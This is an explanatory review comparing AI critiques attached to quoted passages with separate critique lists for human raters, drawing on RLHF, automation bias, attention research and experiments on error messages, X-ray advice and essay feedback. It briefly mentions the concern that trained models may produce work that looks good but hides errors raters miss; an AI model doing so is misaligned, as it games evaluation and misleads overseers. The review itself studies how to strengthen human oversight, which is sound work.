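# AI critiques attached to quoted passages versus separate lists of critiques for human raters

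## The two formats and the four effects to compare

An AI critique is a machine-written statement that a piece of text or code has a particular flaw. Companies and researchers show these critiques to raters, the people who judge an output by scoring it, marking its errors or writing a review. The output may be a summary, a translation, a student essay, a scientific paper or a program, and often another AI system wrote it. Software can attach each critique to the passage it concerns, usually as a highlight with a comment, or it can list the critiques beside the output with no link to particular passages. The choice may affect which flaws raters find or overlook and how long they spend looking.

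Developers use raters' judgments to train AI assistants and to compare finished models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate many outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. An error that raters overlook doesn't lower the rating, so training can reinforce it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives this as the reason for building critics, the AI systems that write the critiques. It warns that without help for raters, models may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people systematically miss.

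People miss errors even when they have time to look. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to find the flaws in short summaries. Some of the summaries were traps that other workers had written to contain a hard-to-detect flaw. Unaided raters, who had no time limit, found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and raters who saw AI critiques found it 45% of the time. Ordinary outputs are probably easier to check than traps, so the 27% should not be read as a general rate. Specialists also miss problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and one of them credited an AI reviewer with a major issue that none of the human reviewers had raised. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which is about the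 short notes that X users add to misleading posts, gives another reason to assist raters: AI might keep them from approving a note merely because it sounds persuasive.

### An example with three flaws

Suppose an AI system has summarized the report of a medical trial, and a rater has to score the summary. The trial is invented.

> The trial enrolled 420 adults with high blood pressure; half took the new drug and half a placebo. After twelve weeks blood pressure had fallen further in the drug group. Every participant completed the study. The analysis leaves out the 18 people who dropped out before week twelve. The researchers recommend a larger trial.

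According to the trial report, 240 adults took part, so the number in the first sentence is wrong. That flaw is in one span (a continuous stretch of characters). The third and fourth sentences contradict each other, but each seems fine alone, so it takes two spans to show the flaw. According to the report, 31 of the 120 people on the drug also had dizziness. The summary omits this, so no span in it contains the flaw.

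### What each format stores and shows

A span-anchored critique consists of a comment, a span and enough information to find the span again. W3C, the consortium that sets standards for the web, describes two ways of recording the place. One is to copy the words, together with a snippet of the text before and after them. For the wrong number, the software would store "420 adults", preceded by "The trial enrolled" and followed by "with high blood pressure". The other is to count characters, so the software would record that the same span starts at position 19 and ends at position 29. Counting avoids copying any text, but the positions become wrong if somebody inserts a word earlier in the document, whereas copied words can still be found. If the same words occur twice with the same neighbours, then under the standard, software should treat both places as the target.

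The rater then sees something like this, with bold type for the highlights:

> The trial enrolled **420 adults** (A) with high blood pressure; half took the new drug and half a placebo. After twelve weeks blood pressure had fallen further in the drug group. **Every participant completed the study.** (B) The analysis excludes **the 18 people who dropped out** (B) before week twelve. The researchers recommend a larger trial.
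>
> A: The number of participants is wrong; the trial report gives 240.
>
> B: The summary contradicts itself about whether anyone dropped out.
>
> No highlight: The summary leaves out dizziness, which affected 31 of the 120 people on the drug.

A critique list stores the comments alone. It may have an order, or a score beside each item, but nothing in the data ties an item to a place. The rater sees the summary without any marks and, next to it:

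> 1. The number of participants is wrong; the trial report gives 240.
> 2. The summary contradicts itself about whether anyone dropped out.
> 3. The summary leaves out dizziness, which affected 31 of the 120 people on the drug.

The rater can match these critiques to the text at a glance in a five-sentence summary, but matching the second one could take several minutes in a forty-page report.

The omission is awkward for the anchored format because the summary contains no passage to attach the critique to. Saunders and colleagues required their raters to highlight a passage in the source text for every critique about missing information, and a passage in the answer for critiques about inaccuracy or incoherence. Under that rule, the dizziness critique belongs on the sentence in the trial report, so it helps only raters who can also see the report.

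Software also has to anchor each comment to the right passage. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing tool that prompts a language model for the exact span, the comment and, where the words occur more than once, some surrounding context. The program searches the document for each span and drops any comment whose span it cannot find. Each comment has a single span, so pointing out the contradiction in the trial summary would take either two comments or one comment that highlights only one of the sentences.

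Many systems fall between the two formats. A list can quote the output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic for computer code that writes plain text in which each comment follows a quotation from the answer. The quotation shows a rater which words to look for, but not where they are. A list can also link to the output. In a side experiment by Saunders and colleagues, clicking a critique highlighted the passages it quoted, and buttons scrolled the text to them.

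Links can run in both directions, as they do in FeedbackWriter, a grading tool that *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested in a university economics course. Clicking a suggestion moves the essay to the relevant sentences, and clicking a highlighted sentence moves the panel to the suggestion. The tool can also show all the judgments on an essay in one table. A last mixed form, familiar from code review, puts comments in the text and adds an overall summary, which can include critiques that don't belong to a particular passage, such as the one about the dizziness.

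### The four effects

Localization means finding where in the output a flaw lies. Raters can sense that the trial summary is unreliable and mark it down without localizing any flaw, and an experimenter can't tell from their scores whether they found one. The experimenter has to ask for the passage, or for a description of the flaw that only someone who had found it could give. A correct highlight is enough to locate the flaw in the participant number. If a highlight covers only one of the two contradictory sentences, the rater still has to find the other.

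Search effort is the time and attention raters spend looking for flaws in the output and for the passage that a given critique is about. Anchoring directly removes the second search, but its effect on the first is less obvious. In interviews before they built FeedbackWriter, Lu and colleagues watched teaching assistants take up one grading criterion after another and skim the essay each time for relevant sentences, a step they single out as time-consuming. Most studies measure search effort by time, which can be misleading because a fast rater may have stopped reading, and a slower one may have found more flaws. Among the raters of Saunders and colleagues, each additional critique found was associated with roughly one more minute of work, so a format that helped people find more flaws could look slower.

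The third effect concerns quoted text, and whether raters can and do check it. When a critique quotes the output or the source, a computer can check whether the quoted words occur in that document. This quote check catches invented quotations, but it doesn't establish whether the critique is right. If a critic quoted the trial report's sentence about the 31 dizzy patients and concluded that 31 people dropped out, the quotation would pass and the critique would still be false. The rater still has to judge the critique, and needs to see the quoted words in context to do so. An item in a plain critique list may quote nothing, which leaves nothing to check mechanically.

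Unflagged flaws are real flaws that no critique or highlight points to. If the critic had overlooked the dizziness, a rater who dealt with the two remaining critiques and moved on would miss it. A study can measure this effect by comparing the share of unflagged flaws missed by raters with critiques to the share of the same flaws missed by unaided raters. This requires a list of the true flaws, so researchers often plant flaws themselves.

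### Precision, recall and automation bias

How much any format can help depends on the critic's precision and recall. Precision is the share of its critiques that are right, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it flags. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a study of video captions, sets similar standards for critiques, which should be accurate, with no invented information, and complete, with no missed errors. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the trial summary. Two correctly flag the participant number and the contradiction, and two are false, including one that says the trial had no placebo group. Two of the four critiques are right, so precision is 50%. The critic flags two of the three real flaws, so recall is 67%. The two false complaints are false flags, and the dizziness is an unflagged flaw.

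Precision and recall tend to trade off, because a critic that makes more claims will find more real flaws but also invent more false ones, as McAleese and colleagues observed with CriticGPT. Recent systems still miss errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a test on scientific papers with planted errors, the best single model found 71.6% of the errors and all the models together found 83.3%. Even a rater who read every model's critiques would have had no warning of about one planted error in six.

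The format should not change either figure if the software shows the same critiques in both formats. But some tools drop comments that they cannot match to a passage, which removes some invented critiques and may also remove correct ones that misquote the text.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its lack of one, without checking. A rater who accepts a false flag gives an unjustly low score, and a rater who assumes unmarked text is sound misses flaws the AI didn't flag. Evidence that people let AI errors pass is easy to find. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Not all of their lapses are automation bias, because an expert working alone might have made the same mistake, and only a comparison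 with unaided raters can separate the two.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) provides a weaker hint. Four people who worked from one shared AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have made their opinions more similar, but four ratings of one paper are too few to establish that.

### What changes along with the format

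A fair test would show two groups of raters the same critiques, attached to quoted passages for one group and in a separate list for the other. In real studies and products, at least four other things tend to change along with the format.

The two formats can differ in what the critiques contain as well as where they appear. Lou and colleagues compared anchored comments with a chat window for students revising essays. Chat replies averaged 302 words, while the anchored version produced about 14 or 15 comments per task, of about 29 words each. The chat also supplied whole rewritten passages, which students pasted in. Any difference in what the students did could therefore come from the position of the feedback or from the kind of feedback they received.

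The number of critiques shown can affect how many more raters find, even when the format stays the same. In an early trial by Saunders and colleagues, raters without help found 0.74 critiques per summary on average, those who saw four AI critiques found 1.06, and those who saw eight found 1.31. A study that compared eight listed critiques with three highlights would therefore mix the effect of number with the effect of format. The order of the items and any scores beside them can also influence raters. In the main experiment, the list ran from the critique the model scored as most helpful to the one it scored as least helpful.

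Pre-filling means placing the critic's marks or comments in the rater's form before work starts, so the rater can keep, edit, delete or add to them. This makes agreeing with the critic the easiest option. McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the whole review, and some translation studies pre-fill error spans. Saunders and colleagues left the form blank but gave each critique a button that copied it in. Lu and colleagues also had FeedbackWriter start with empty boxes, to discourage overreliance on the AI. Highlights often come with pre-filling and lists often don't, so the effects of highlighting and pre-filling can be mistaken for each other.

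The formats can also differ in when the rater sees the critique. A rater who has already formed a view uses the critique as a second opinion, but one who reads it first may let it shape how they read the output. The teaching assistants whom Lu and colleagues interviewed wanted to judge each essay before seeing the AI's suggestions. A list can be hidden behind a button until the rater has done so. Highlights usually appear with the text, unless the designer hides them at first.

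*Embedding User Comments into Long-Form Reading* (2025) comes closer to a clean comparison. It compared three layouts that place comments in or near an article's text with a detached list at the end, and each comment was linked to the same passage in every layout. However, the comments were written by readers, and the participants were not rating anything. No published experiment appears to make the same comparison with AI critiques and human raters. The nearest is Saunders and colleagues' side experiment with clickable quotations, which kept the critiques in a list and added only links to the text. The links saved raters a little under a minute and did not change the number of critiques they found.

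## What theory predicts about search, attention and missed flaws

A rater who receives a critique has to read it, find the passage it is about, judge whether the claim is right, and search the rest of the output for flaws the critic missed. For example, if a critic's list includes the claim that a trial summary contradicts itself about dropouts, the rater reads the claim, scans the summary for sentences about people leaving the trial, compares the two that turn up, and then looks for other flaws. An anchor removes the need to find the passage. If the software highlights both sentences, the rater can compare them right after reading the critique.

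Attaching critiques to quoted passages saves raters more time when there are more critiques and the output is longer. If it takes 20 seconds to find each passage in a long output, a rater with a list of eight critiques spends 160 seconds searching. False flags can take longer still. If a listed critique objects to a statement that the output doesn't contain, the rater has to go through the whole text before concluding that the statement isn't there.

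The rater still has to do the other steps. To judge the critique of the participant number, the rater must find the figure of 240 in the trial report, unless the software links to that passage as well. There is also as much unmarked text as before, although the rater may now read less of it. A rater searching for a listed passage rereads other sentences on the way and may notice a flaw that the critic missed. With an anchored critique, the rater skips that rereading and loses that chance to notice a missed flaw.

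Psychologists have studied three effects relevant to these steps: people perform worse when they split their attention, visual cues draw their attention, and they tend to miss a second target after finding a first. These experiments didn't involve AI critiques or people rating an output, so they suggest which direction an effect might take but not how large it would be.

### Splitting attention between two texts

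People tend to learn less when they have to combine two sources presented separately than when the same sources are presented together. Psychologists call this the split-attention effect. The usual explanation, from cognitive load theory, is that people can hold only a little in mind at once, so a learner who keeps one piece of information in mind while looking for the other has less capacity left for understanding either. Jang, Schunn and Nokes (2011) describe this as the extra processing needed to coordinate attention across different places.

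Much of this research concerns text and diagrams, but *The split-attention effect as a factor in the design of instruction* (Chandler and Sweller, 1992) includes an experiment that used only text. Research reports in psychology and education usually separate passages that refer to each other. In the experiment, one group of students read such passages together and another group read them apart. The students who read them together spent less time on the material and did better on the test questions. A critique also refers to the sentence it criticizes, so this experiment is the closest that split-attention research comes to comparing critiques attached to quoted passages with critiques in a separate list.

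The psychologist Richard Mayer's spatial contiguity principle similarly recommends placing related words and pictures near each other in teaching materials. Meta-analyses by Ginns (2006) and by Schroeder and Cenkci (2018), *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, support the general effect. Its size seems to depend on how complicated the material is. For simple material, Ginns found a benefit of only 0.28 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On that evidence, anchors should help a rater little with a short summary and more with a long report that requires keeping several facts in mind.

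Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, list several recent studies that failed to replicate the split-attention effect. The explanation for the effect is even less certain. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020) reviewed the evidence on mental load in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* and noted that it wasn't clear why the principle holds. According to Zhang and colleagues, most studies that measured load could not confirm that separated materials impose more of it. The students in these experiments could also assume that their material was correct, whereas a rater has to consider that the critique may be wrong. Putting a critique beside its passage might make it easier to understand without making the rater any better at rejecting a false one.

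### The pull of a visual cue

A highlight also shows the rater where to look. In an experiment by Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), reported in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, people kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and pressed a key when a small square appeared to the left or right. One second earlier, a cue had indicated one side, and the square appeared on that side 80% of the time. Compared with a neutral cue, a correct cue sped up people's responses, and an incorrect cue slowed them by about the same amount. Their eyes hardly moved, so the difference must have come from attention.

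In another experiment, Posner and colleagues either cued the most likely place on every trial or announced it once at the start of a block of trials. After the single announcement, people were still slower when the signal appeared elsewhere, but they were no longer reliably faster when it appeared where they expected it.

If highlights work in the same way, raters will notice flaws in marked passages more readily and flaws elsewhere less readily. But the people in these experiments were detecting a signal in an otherwise empty field, which takes a fraction of a second. A rater has minutes and can reread a paragraph, so getting to the unmarked text later does no harm if the rater does eventually read it.

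Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, used a task somewhat closer to a rater's. Their 56 participants searched a room containing 48 objects for one they had just seen, either unaided or with an augmented reality headset whose cues were sometimes wrong. As the title indicates, the cues made searching fast and accurate but could be too compelling. Following a cue is reasonable if it is usually right. A rater who knows that a critic finds most flaws therefore has some reason to spend less time on unmarked text, but not checking that text at all is automation bias.

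### Satisfaction of search

In the 1960s, the radiologists Tuddenham and Smith described how a radiologist who finds one abnormality in an X-ray becomes more likely to miss another in the same image. They thought that the first discovery satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking, and the pattern became known as satisfaction of search. Raters might likewise stop looking for flaws once a few good critiques seem enough to justify a score.

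Later researchers confirmed the pattern but disagreed about its cause. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) discuss two explanations other than early stopping in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. Under the perceptual-set theory, finding a target prepares people to look for similar ones. A rater who has just confirmed that the participant number is wrong might check the other numbers and miss the contradiction. Under the resource-depletion theory, the target already found occupies attention and memory that people need to recognize the next one.

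Early stopping lost favour as an explanation for missed targets when Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats the idea as refuted, but an experiment by Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, supports it. They asked 60 people to find faint faces hidden in photographs of forests and jungles, and to average no more than 30 seconds per picture. Participants found the hard-to-see faces 58.3% of the time when the picture contained no other face, and 48.1% of the time when it also contained an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they gave up after 12.8 seconds of searching if they had found an easy face, and after 16.5 seconds if the hard face was the only one there. Participants who generally searched longer after finding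 an easy face also found more of the hard ones.

In a smaller test with 18 radiologists, the detection rate for hard faces fell from 68.5% to 50.0% when an easy face was present. The time limit probably encouraged people to stop early. Hollingworth and colleagues intended this, because radiologists also work under time pressure. Raters who are paid a fixed amount per item have a similar incentive to stop early.

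Early stopping doesn't explain every miss, though. In one study that Adamo and colleagues review, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Similarly, a rater might read a flawed sentence, such as "Every participant completed the study", and see nothing wrong with it. Getting raters to read to the end won't prevent such misses.

Satisfaction of search is a risk with both formats, since a list also shows the rater some flaws. Some evidence even suggests that marking the known flaws could help. In *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, Cain and Mitroff (2013) found that people were better at finding the remaining targets when a target they had found disappeared or took on a distinctive colour, but not when an ordinary distractor replaced it. They concluded that remembering the found target did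 more harm than its visual prominence. A highlight might likewise spare raters from remembering which passages they have dealt with. However, the colours in this experiment marked targets people had already found themselves, whereas a critic's highlights mark claims nobody has checked. A highlight that changed colour once the rater had ruled on the critique would be closer to what the experiment tested.

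### A break-even model

Anchoring may therefore help raters with the flaws the critic flags and hurt them with the flaws it misses. The balance depends on critic recall, and a small model shows how. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built a model of this kind for radiologists who read mammograms with computer prompts. They separated the cancers that the computer had prompted from those it had missed, and gave the radiologist a different chance of error in each group. Applied to critiques and written in terms of success, their equation becomes:

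share of flaws caught = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

In this model, *r* is critic recall, *c* is the chance that the rater confirms a flaw the critic flagged, and *u* is the chance that the rater finds a flaw the critic missed. Suppose that *c* is 0.80 and *u* is 0.40 with a separate list, and that attaching critiques to quoted passages raises *c* to 0.90 but lowers *u* to 0.25. These values are hypothetical and do not come from any experiment.

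| Critic recall | Caught with a list | Caught with anchors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 57.5% | −2.5 points |
| 0.6 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 68.0% | 70.5% | +2.5 points |

The two formats do equally well when recall equals the loss in *u* divided by the sum of the gain in *c* and the loss in *u*, here 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.6. At the 71.6% recall of the best single model in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, anchoring would gain about 2.9 percentage points. The break-even recall depends heavily on the assumptions. If the critic misses mainly subtle flaws that raters seldom find either, *u* might fall only from 0.10 to 0.05, and with the same gain in *c*, anchoring would do better at any recall above one third.

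For this reason, averages over easy and difficult flaws can mislead. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic numbers. On easy cancers, the radiologist misses 14% of those the computer prompts and 18% of those it doesn't, so the prompt makes little difference. On difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. If nine cancers in ten are easy, the radiologist misses 18.9% overall. Making the computer ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. An experiment that compares formats should therefore measure *u* on flaws the critic actually misses, because flaws planted at random may be easier or harder for raters to find.

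The model also treats *c* and *u* as fixed, but Strigini and colleagues warn that they may not be. As a critic improves, raters may check less, so *u* could fall as *r* rises. The difference between *c* and *u* also doesn't show how much the critic helps, because a rater with a faulty critic may do better or worse than one with no critic. To measure that, raters must judge the same cases with and without the critic. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed judgments of this kind, made by 50 professionals on 180 mammograms, in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*.

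The equation leaves out false flags. A rater who accepted every critique without reading the output would have a perfect *c* of 1, but would also mark the output down for every flaw the critic had invented. The equation also leaves out time, so a format that catches 2 points more looks better even if it takes twice as long. And it counts every flaw equally, though most people would rather catch the missing dizziness in the trial summary than a misspelled word. A format that helped with trivial flaws at the expense of serious ones could score higher in the table and still be worse.

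### Predictions that evidence can test

If attaching critiques to quoted passages helps raters mainly by sparing them a search, it should save the most time on long outputs with many critiques and almost none on short ones. Raters should also confirm more of the correct critiques, especially where the passage is hard to find, because a rater working from a separate list may give up looking and dismiss a correct critique.

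If highlights draw attention away from the rest of the text, raters who see them should miss more unflagged flaws than raters who see the same critiques in a list, and should spend less time on unmarked passages. If so, hiding the highlights until the rater has read the output once should reduce both effects. Strigini and colleagues considered a similar procedure, in which the radiologist examines the films alone before looking at the prompts. They thought it would protect the radiologist's own judgment but doubted that people would follow it unless the set-up made them. The perceptual-set theory also predicts that, in both formats, raters will be most likely to miss unflagged flaws that differ in kind from the flagged ones.

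Anchoring could instead raise *u*, if raters use the time and attention they save on looking up passages to examine the rest of the output. Anchoring would then be better at any level of recall, provided that it didn't lower *c*. Whether raters do this may depend on how their time is managed and paid for. Raters with a fixed time per output can use the saved time to read further, while raters paid per output gain by moving on to the next one. Saunders and colleagues found that clickable quotations saved raters time but didn't help them find more critiques, which fits moving on better than further reading. But their count of critiques doesn't separate flagged flaws from unflagged ones. To tell the two predictions apart, an experimenter would have to record how long raters spend on unmarked text and how many of the unflagged flaws in it they find.

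## Experiments that change where comments appear

A limited search found no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that shows raters the same AI critiques in the text and in a separate list, although it could have missed one. The closest experiments moved similar material: error messages in web forms, AI advice about X-rays, co-authors' comments, and AI feedback on student essays. They provide evidence mainly about time and accuracy, and very little about flaws that no comment points to.

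### Error messages in a web form

The web-form experiment comes closest to changing only a message's position. In *User-friendly locations of error messages in web forms*, Seckler, Tuch and colleagues (2012) had 303 people order an item from a mock online clothing shop. During checkout, four forms each returned an error message, such as the required format for a date of birth or a notice that the chosen payment method was unavailable. The software randomly assigned each shopper one position for all four messages: to the right or left of the faulty field, directly above or below it, or at the top or bottom of the whole form.

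The messages at the top and bottom had an extra line naming the field, since shoppers would otherwise have had to guess it. They therefore resemble a critique list whose items name the sentence or function at fault. Seckler and colleagues timed how long shoppers took to first click in the faulty field, which is close to a pure measure of localization.

| Faulty field | Message next to the field (range over four positions) | Message at the top | Message at the bottom |
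|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 3.7–4.3 s | 4.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Date of birth | 3.0–3.6 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Payment method | 2.8–3.1 s | 3.9 s | 5.3 s |
| Confirmation code | 2.4–3.0 s | 3.4 s | 3.6 s |

On all four forms, shoppers reached the field reliably sooner when the message was next to it than when it was at the top or bottom. The side of the field made no reliable difference. But in a later eye-tracking study with 32 participants, *User-Friendly Locations of Error Messages in Web Forms*, people spotted messages to the right of the field fastest.

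The position of the error message affected the time to complete the whole form on only two forms, those for the password and the payment method. On both, the message at the bottom was more than 300 pixels from the faulty field, compared with 150 or less on the other two forms. Shoppers finished the payment form in 11.0 seconds when the message was at the bottom and in 6.5 to 7.9 seconds when it was next to the field. This fits the prediction that anchoring saves more time in longer outputs. But there were only four forms, and their errors also differed in kind, so distance may not be the whole explanation.

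Position also affected whether people corrected the error. Shoppers had to read the date and payment messages carefully, because nothing else on the form explained what to do. With the payment message at the top, 21.2% of shoppers repeated the error, compared with 17.3% when it was at the bottom and between 4.3% and 9.8% when it was next to the field. For the date of birth message, the bottom was clearly the worst position, at 31.3%, but the top (18.2%) did slightly better than just below the field (20.0%). For a rater, the equivalent of a repeated error would be skipping or misreading a listed critique.

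An earlier experiment by Mockovak, which Seckler and colleagues review, found no significant difference between messages at the top of a page and messages directly under the item. Up to 40% of its 42 participants missed a message when it first appeared. That experiment was much smaller, and most of its messages let participants continue without fixing anything.

Messages close to the field weren't always easy to use. People rated mental workload highest for messages at the bottom of the form and for those directly above the field. Seckler and colleagues suggest that people may have confused the messages above the field with its label. Comments squeezed into a crowded margin could cause similar trouble.

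The shoppers couldn't reject a false error message. The shop reported a password mismatch even if they had typed the same password twice, and they had to retype it to continue. A rater can dismiss a critique, so the experiment can't show whether placing a false critique next to its passage makes it more convincing.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

In a 2022 online experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. They opened each image first and then read a suggested diagnosis that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was correct for six images and wrong for two, and the physicians could accept, edit or reject it.

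One group saw a box on the X-ray around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

| Suggested diagnosis | Correct final diagnoses, box | Correct final diagnoses, comparison image | Time on advice, box | Time on advice, comparison image |
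|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw a box were right 7.5 percentage points more often, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, they were right 2.5 points less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only 429 of the 1,735 diagnoses involved wrong advice, too few to rule out a harmful effect large enough to matter.

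The boxes saved about four seconds per image whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers also combined speed and agreement into one measure, which is high when a physician quickly adopts the advice. Physicians who saw the boxes scored higher on it, even when the analysis included only wrong advice. So marking a region seems to speed up acceptance of bad advice as well as good, although it didn't clearly lead to more wrong diagnoses in this study.

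Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the advice is correct. If the table's percentages are accurate, boxes raise overall accuracy whenever more than a quarter of the advice is correct. In the experiment, three quarters of it was, and at that rate physicians would be right 75.5% of the time with boxes and 70.5% with comparison images. The threshold is very uncertain, however, because the loss from wrong advice was poorly measured. If that loss were 7.5 points instead of 2.5, at least half the advice would have to be correct. This calculation is about the critic's precision, whereas the earlier break-even model was about its recall.

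The benefit also varied by image. With correct advice, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image. For a collapsed right lung, the figure was 97% in both groups. A box may help most when the abnormality is hard to find, though the difference is partly because easy images leave little room for improvement. Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 100 diagnoses.

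Radiologists benefited from boxes only when the AI's stated confidence was low, and the other physicians benefited only when it was high. The boxes were also looser at low confidence, so stated confidence was not the only thing that changed. Neither kind of explanation was reliably rated more useful, so asking raters which format they find more useful might miss a real difference in how well the formats work.

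The main weakness for comparing formats is that the two groups received different explanations as well as different information about location. The comparison image gave physicians a second picture to study, which alone could account for the extra four seconds. The equivalent for a text would be to highlight the faulty sentence for one group and show the other group a similar mistake from another document. The explanation can matter even if location plays no part. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026) reports that radiologists made the best diagnoses when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

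One of the X-rays with wrong advice does resemble an output with an unflagged flaw. The patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, but the AI labeled the image normal. Five of the 23 physicians in the box group who received this advice found the hernia anyway, as did five of the 25 in the other group. These numbers are too small to show whether the boxes helped or hurt. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how many physicians would have found the hernia on their own.

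### Comments on shared documents and essays

Experiments on written documents are closer to a rater's work, but they are less controlled. *The Annotators' Perspective on Co-authoring with Structured Annotations* describes how co-authors often put their general remarks in an email with the document attached, and then have to give directions such as "see page 2, paragraph 3" or paste in the passage they mean. Zheng, Booth and McGrenere (2006) built a tool that kept such remarks inside the document and linked each one to the edits and comments it concerned. They had 20 people work through a document containing co-authors' annotations, and these people were faster and more accurate with the tool than with a system that offered only ordinary edits and comments.

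This result favours links over detached remarks on both time and accuracy. But the tool also sorted related comments into groups, and the grouping may have helped as much as the links. The ordinary comments were anchored in both systems, so only the placement of the general remarks differed. Using a co-author's comments is also a different task from deciding whether an AI critic is right.

The interface can also change what people write in their comments. Wojahn, Neuwirth and Bullock (1998) studied this among co-authors in *Effects of Interfaces for Annotation on Communication in a Collaborative Task*. According to Lou and colleagues, the interface's design affected the number and kind of issues collaborators discussed. *The Annotators’ Perspective on Co-authoring with Structured Annotations* recounts that people wrote short annotations with little explanation when annotations were difficult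 to produce. That finding is about writing comments, so it doesn't show which format helps a reader. But an AI critic may likewise write different critiques when asked for anchored comments than when asked for a list, so researchers who compare the formats should generate the critiques once and use them in both.

Lou and colleagues compared anchored AI comments with a chat window without that control, but their results are still useful for what they show about effort. Twenty-two university students each revised four essays, two with anchored comments and two with the chat window, and had eight minutes per essay. With each version, they revised one essay for grammar and wording and the other for argument and structure.

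When the students worked on wording, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time with the chat version and 35 with the anchored version. They changed 22.5% of the document with chat and 6.8% with anchored comments. When they worked on structure, they still pasted longer passages from the chat, but the share of the document they changed did not differ reliably between versions. The students spent similar amounts of time with both versions, as expected with an eight-minute limit.

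Students felt more in control with anchored comments but also reported more mental and physical effort, whereas split-attention research would predict less effort. This is probably because the chat let students skip most of the work. One student described reading over the revised essay and pasting in the whole thing, whereas the anchored suggestions came a little at a time and students had to think about them. If raters responded the same way, anchored critiques would make them check more.

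In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, physicians who saw boxes accepted advice faster. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how easily people can accept everything at once. Physicians in both groups could accept a suggestion without modifying it, so the box only gave them another reason to do so. Students could accept a complete rewrite in the chat but had to deal with anchored comments one by one. If so, adding an "accept all" button to an anchored format could remove the benefit that Lou and colleagues found. They didn't test this, and they measured how students edited the essays rather than how many flaws remained.

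### Long texts and code

The time saving is the result most likely to apply to raters. Shoppers lost a second or two on forms with only a few labelled fields. The loss should be larger in a long report, but we can't calculate how much larger from these experiments.

A well-written list can provide some of the benefit of attached comments. If an item quotes the output exactly, the rater can paste the quotation into the search box. In code, an item can give a file name and line number, which identifies the location as the field label did in the checkout experiment and lets the rater jump to it. A list with these references should therefore be less of a disadvantage in code than in prose. Both formats help less when a bug arises from two functions in different files, because going to one of them doesn't explain the problem.

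The gain in accuracy is less likely to carry over in full. A radiologist can often see the fracture inside the box, but the evidence against a highlighted claim may be in another document. The gain from highlights should be closer to the X-ray result when the flaw is visible in the passage itself, such as a sum that doesn't add up or code that uses a variable before defining it.

The physicians also looked at each X-ray before any box appeared, so the boxes could not influence their first look. An experiment with this order may underestimate how much highlights that appear together with the text draw attention away from unmarked passages.

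Neither the checkout experiment nor the X-ray experiment was suited to measuring that loss of attention. The checkout forms showed one error at a time, and shoppers could not continue until they had dealt with it. The physicians gave one diagnosis per image. When a critic has missed something, a rater has to keep looking after dealing with the problems it did point out, and neither task gave people a reason to do that.

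## Experiments that give raters critiques written by language models

Raters who have to list every flaw they can find have a reason to keep looking. OpenAI gave raters this task in two studies, one on text summaries in 2022 and one on computer code in 2024. In the first, the AI critiques appeared in a list. In the second, each comment followed a quotation from the code, and the reviewer's form already contained the critic's comments. Both critics are several model generations old, so the studies are weak evidence of how many flaws a current critic would catch. They are more useful as a record of how the two formats developed and what raters did with them.

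### A list of up to eight critiques

Saunders and colleagues used summaries that answer a question, such as what a story's setting is, about a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web article. The raters, contractors paid hourly by OpenAI, had to list as many different flaws as they could think of while reading only as much of the source as they needed. They also judged each flaw's severity and scored the summary from 1 to 7.

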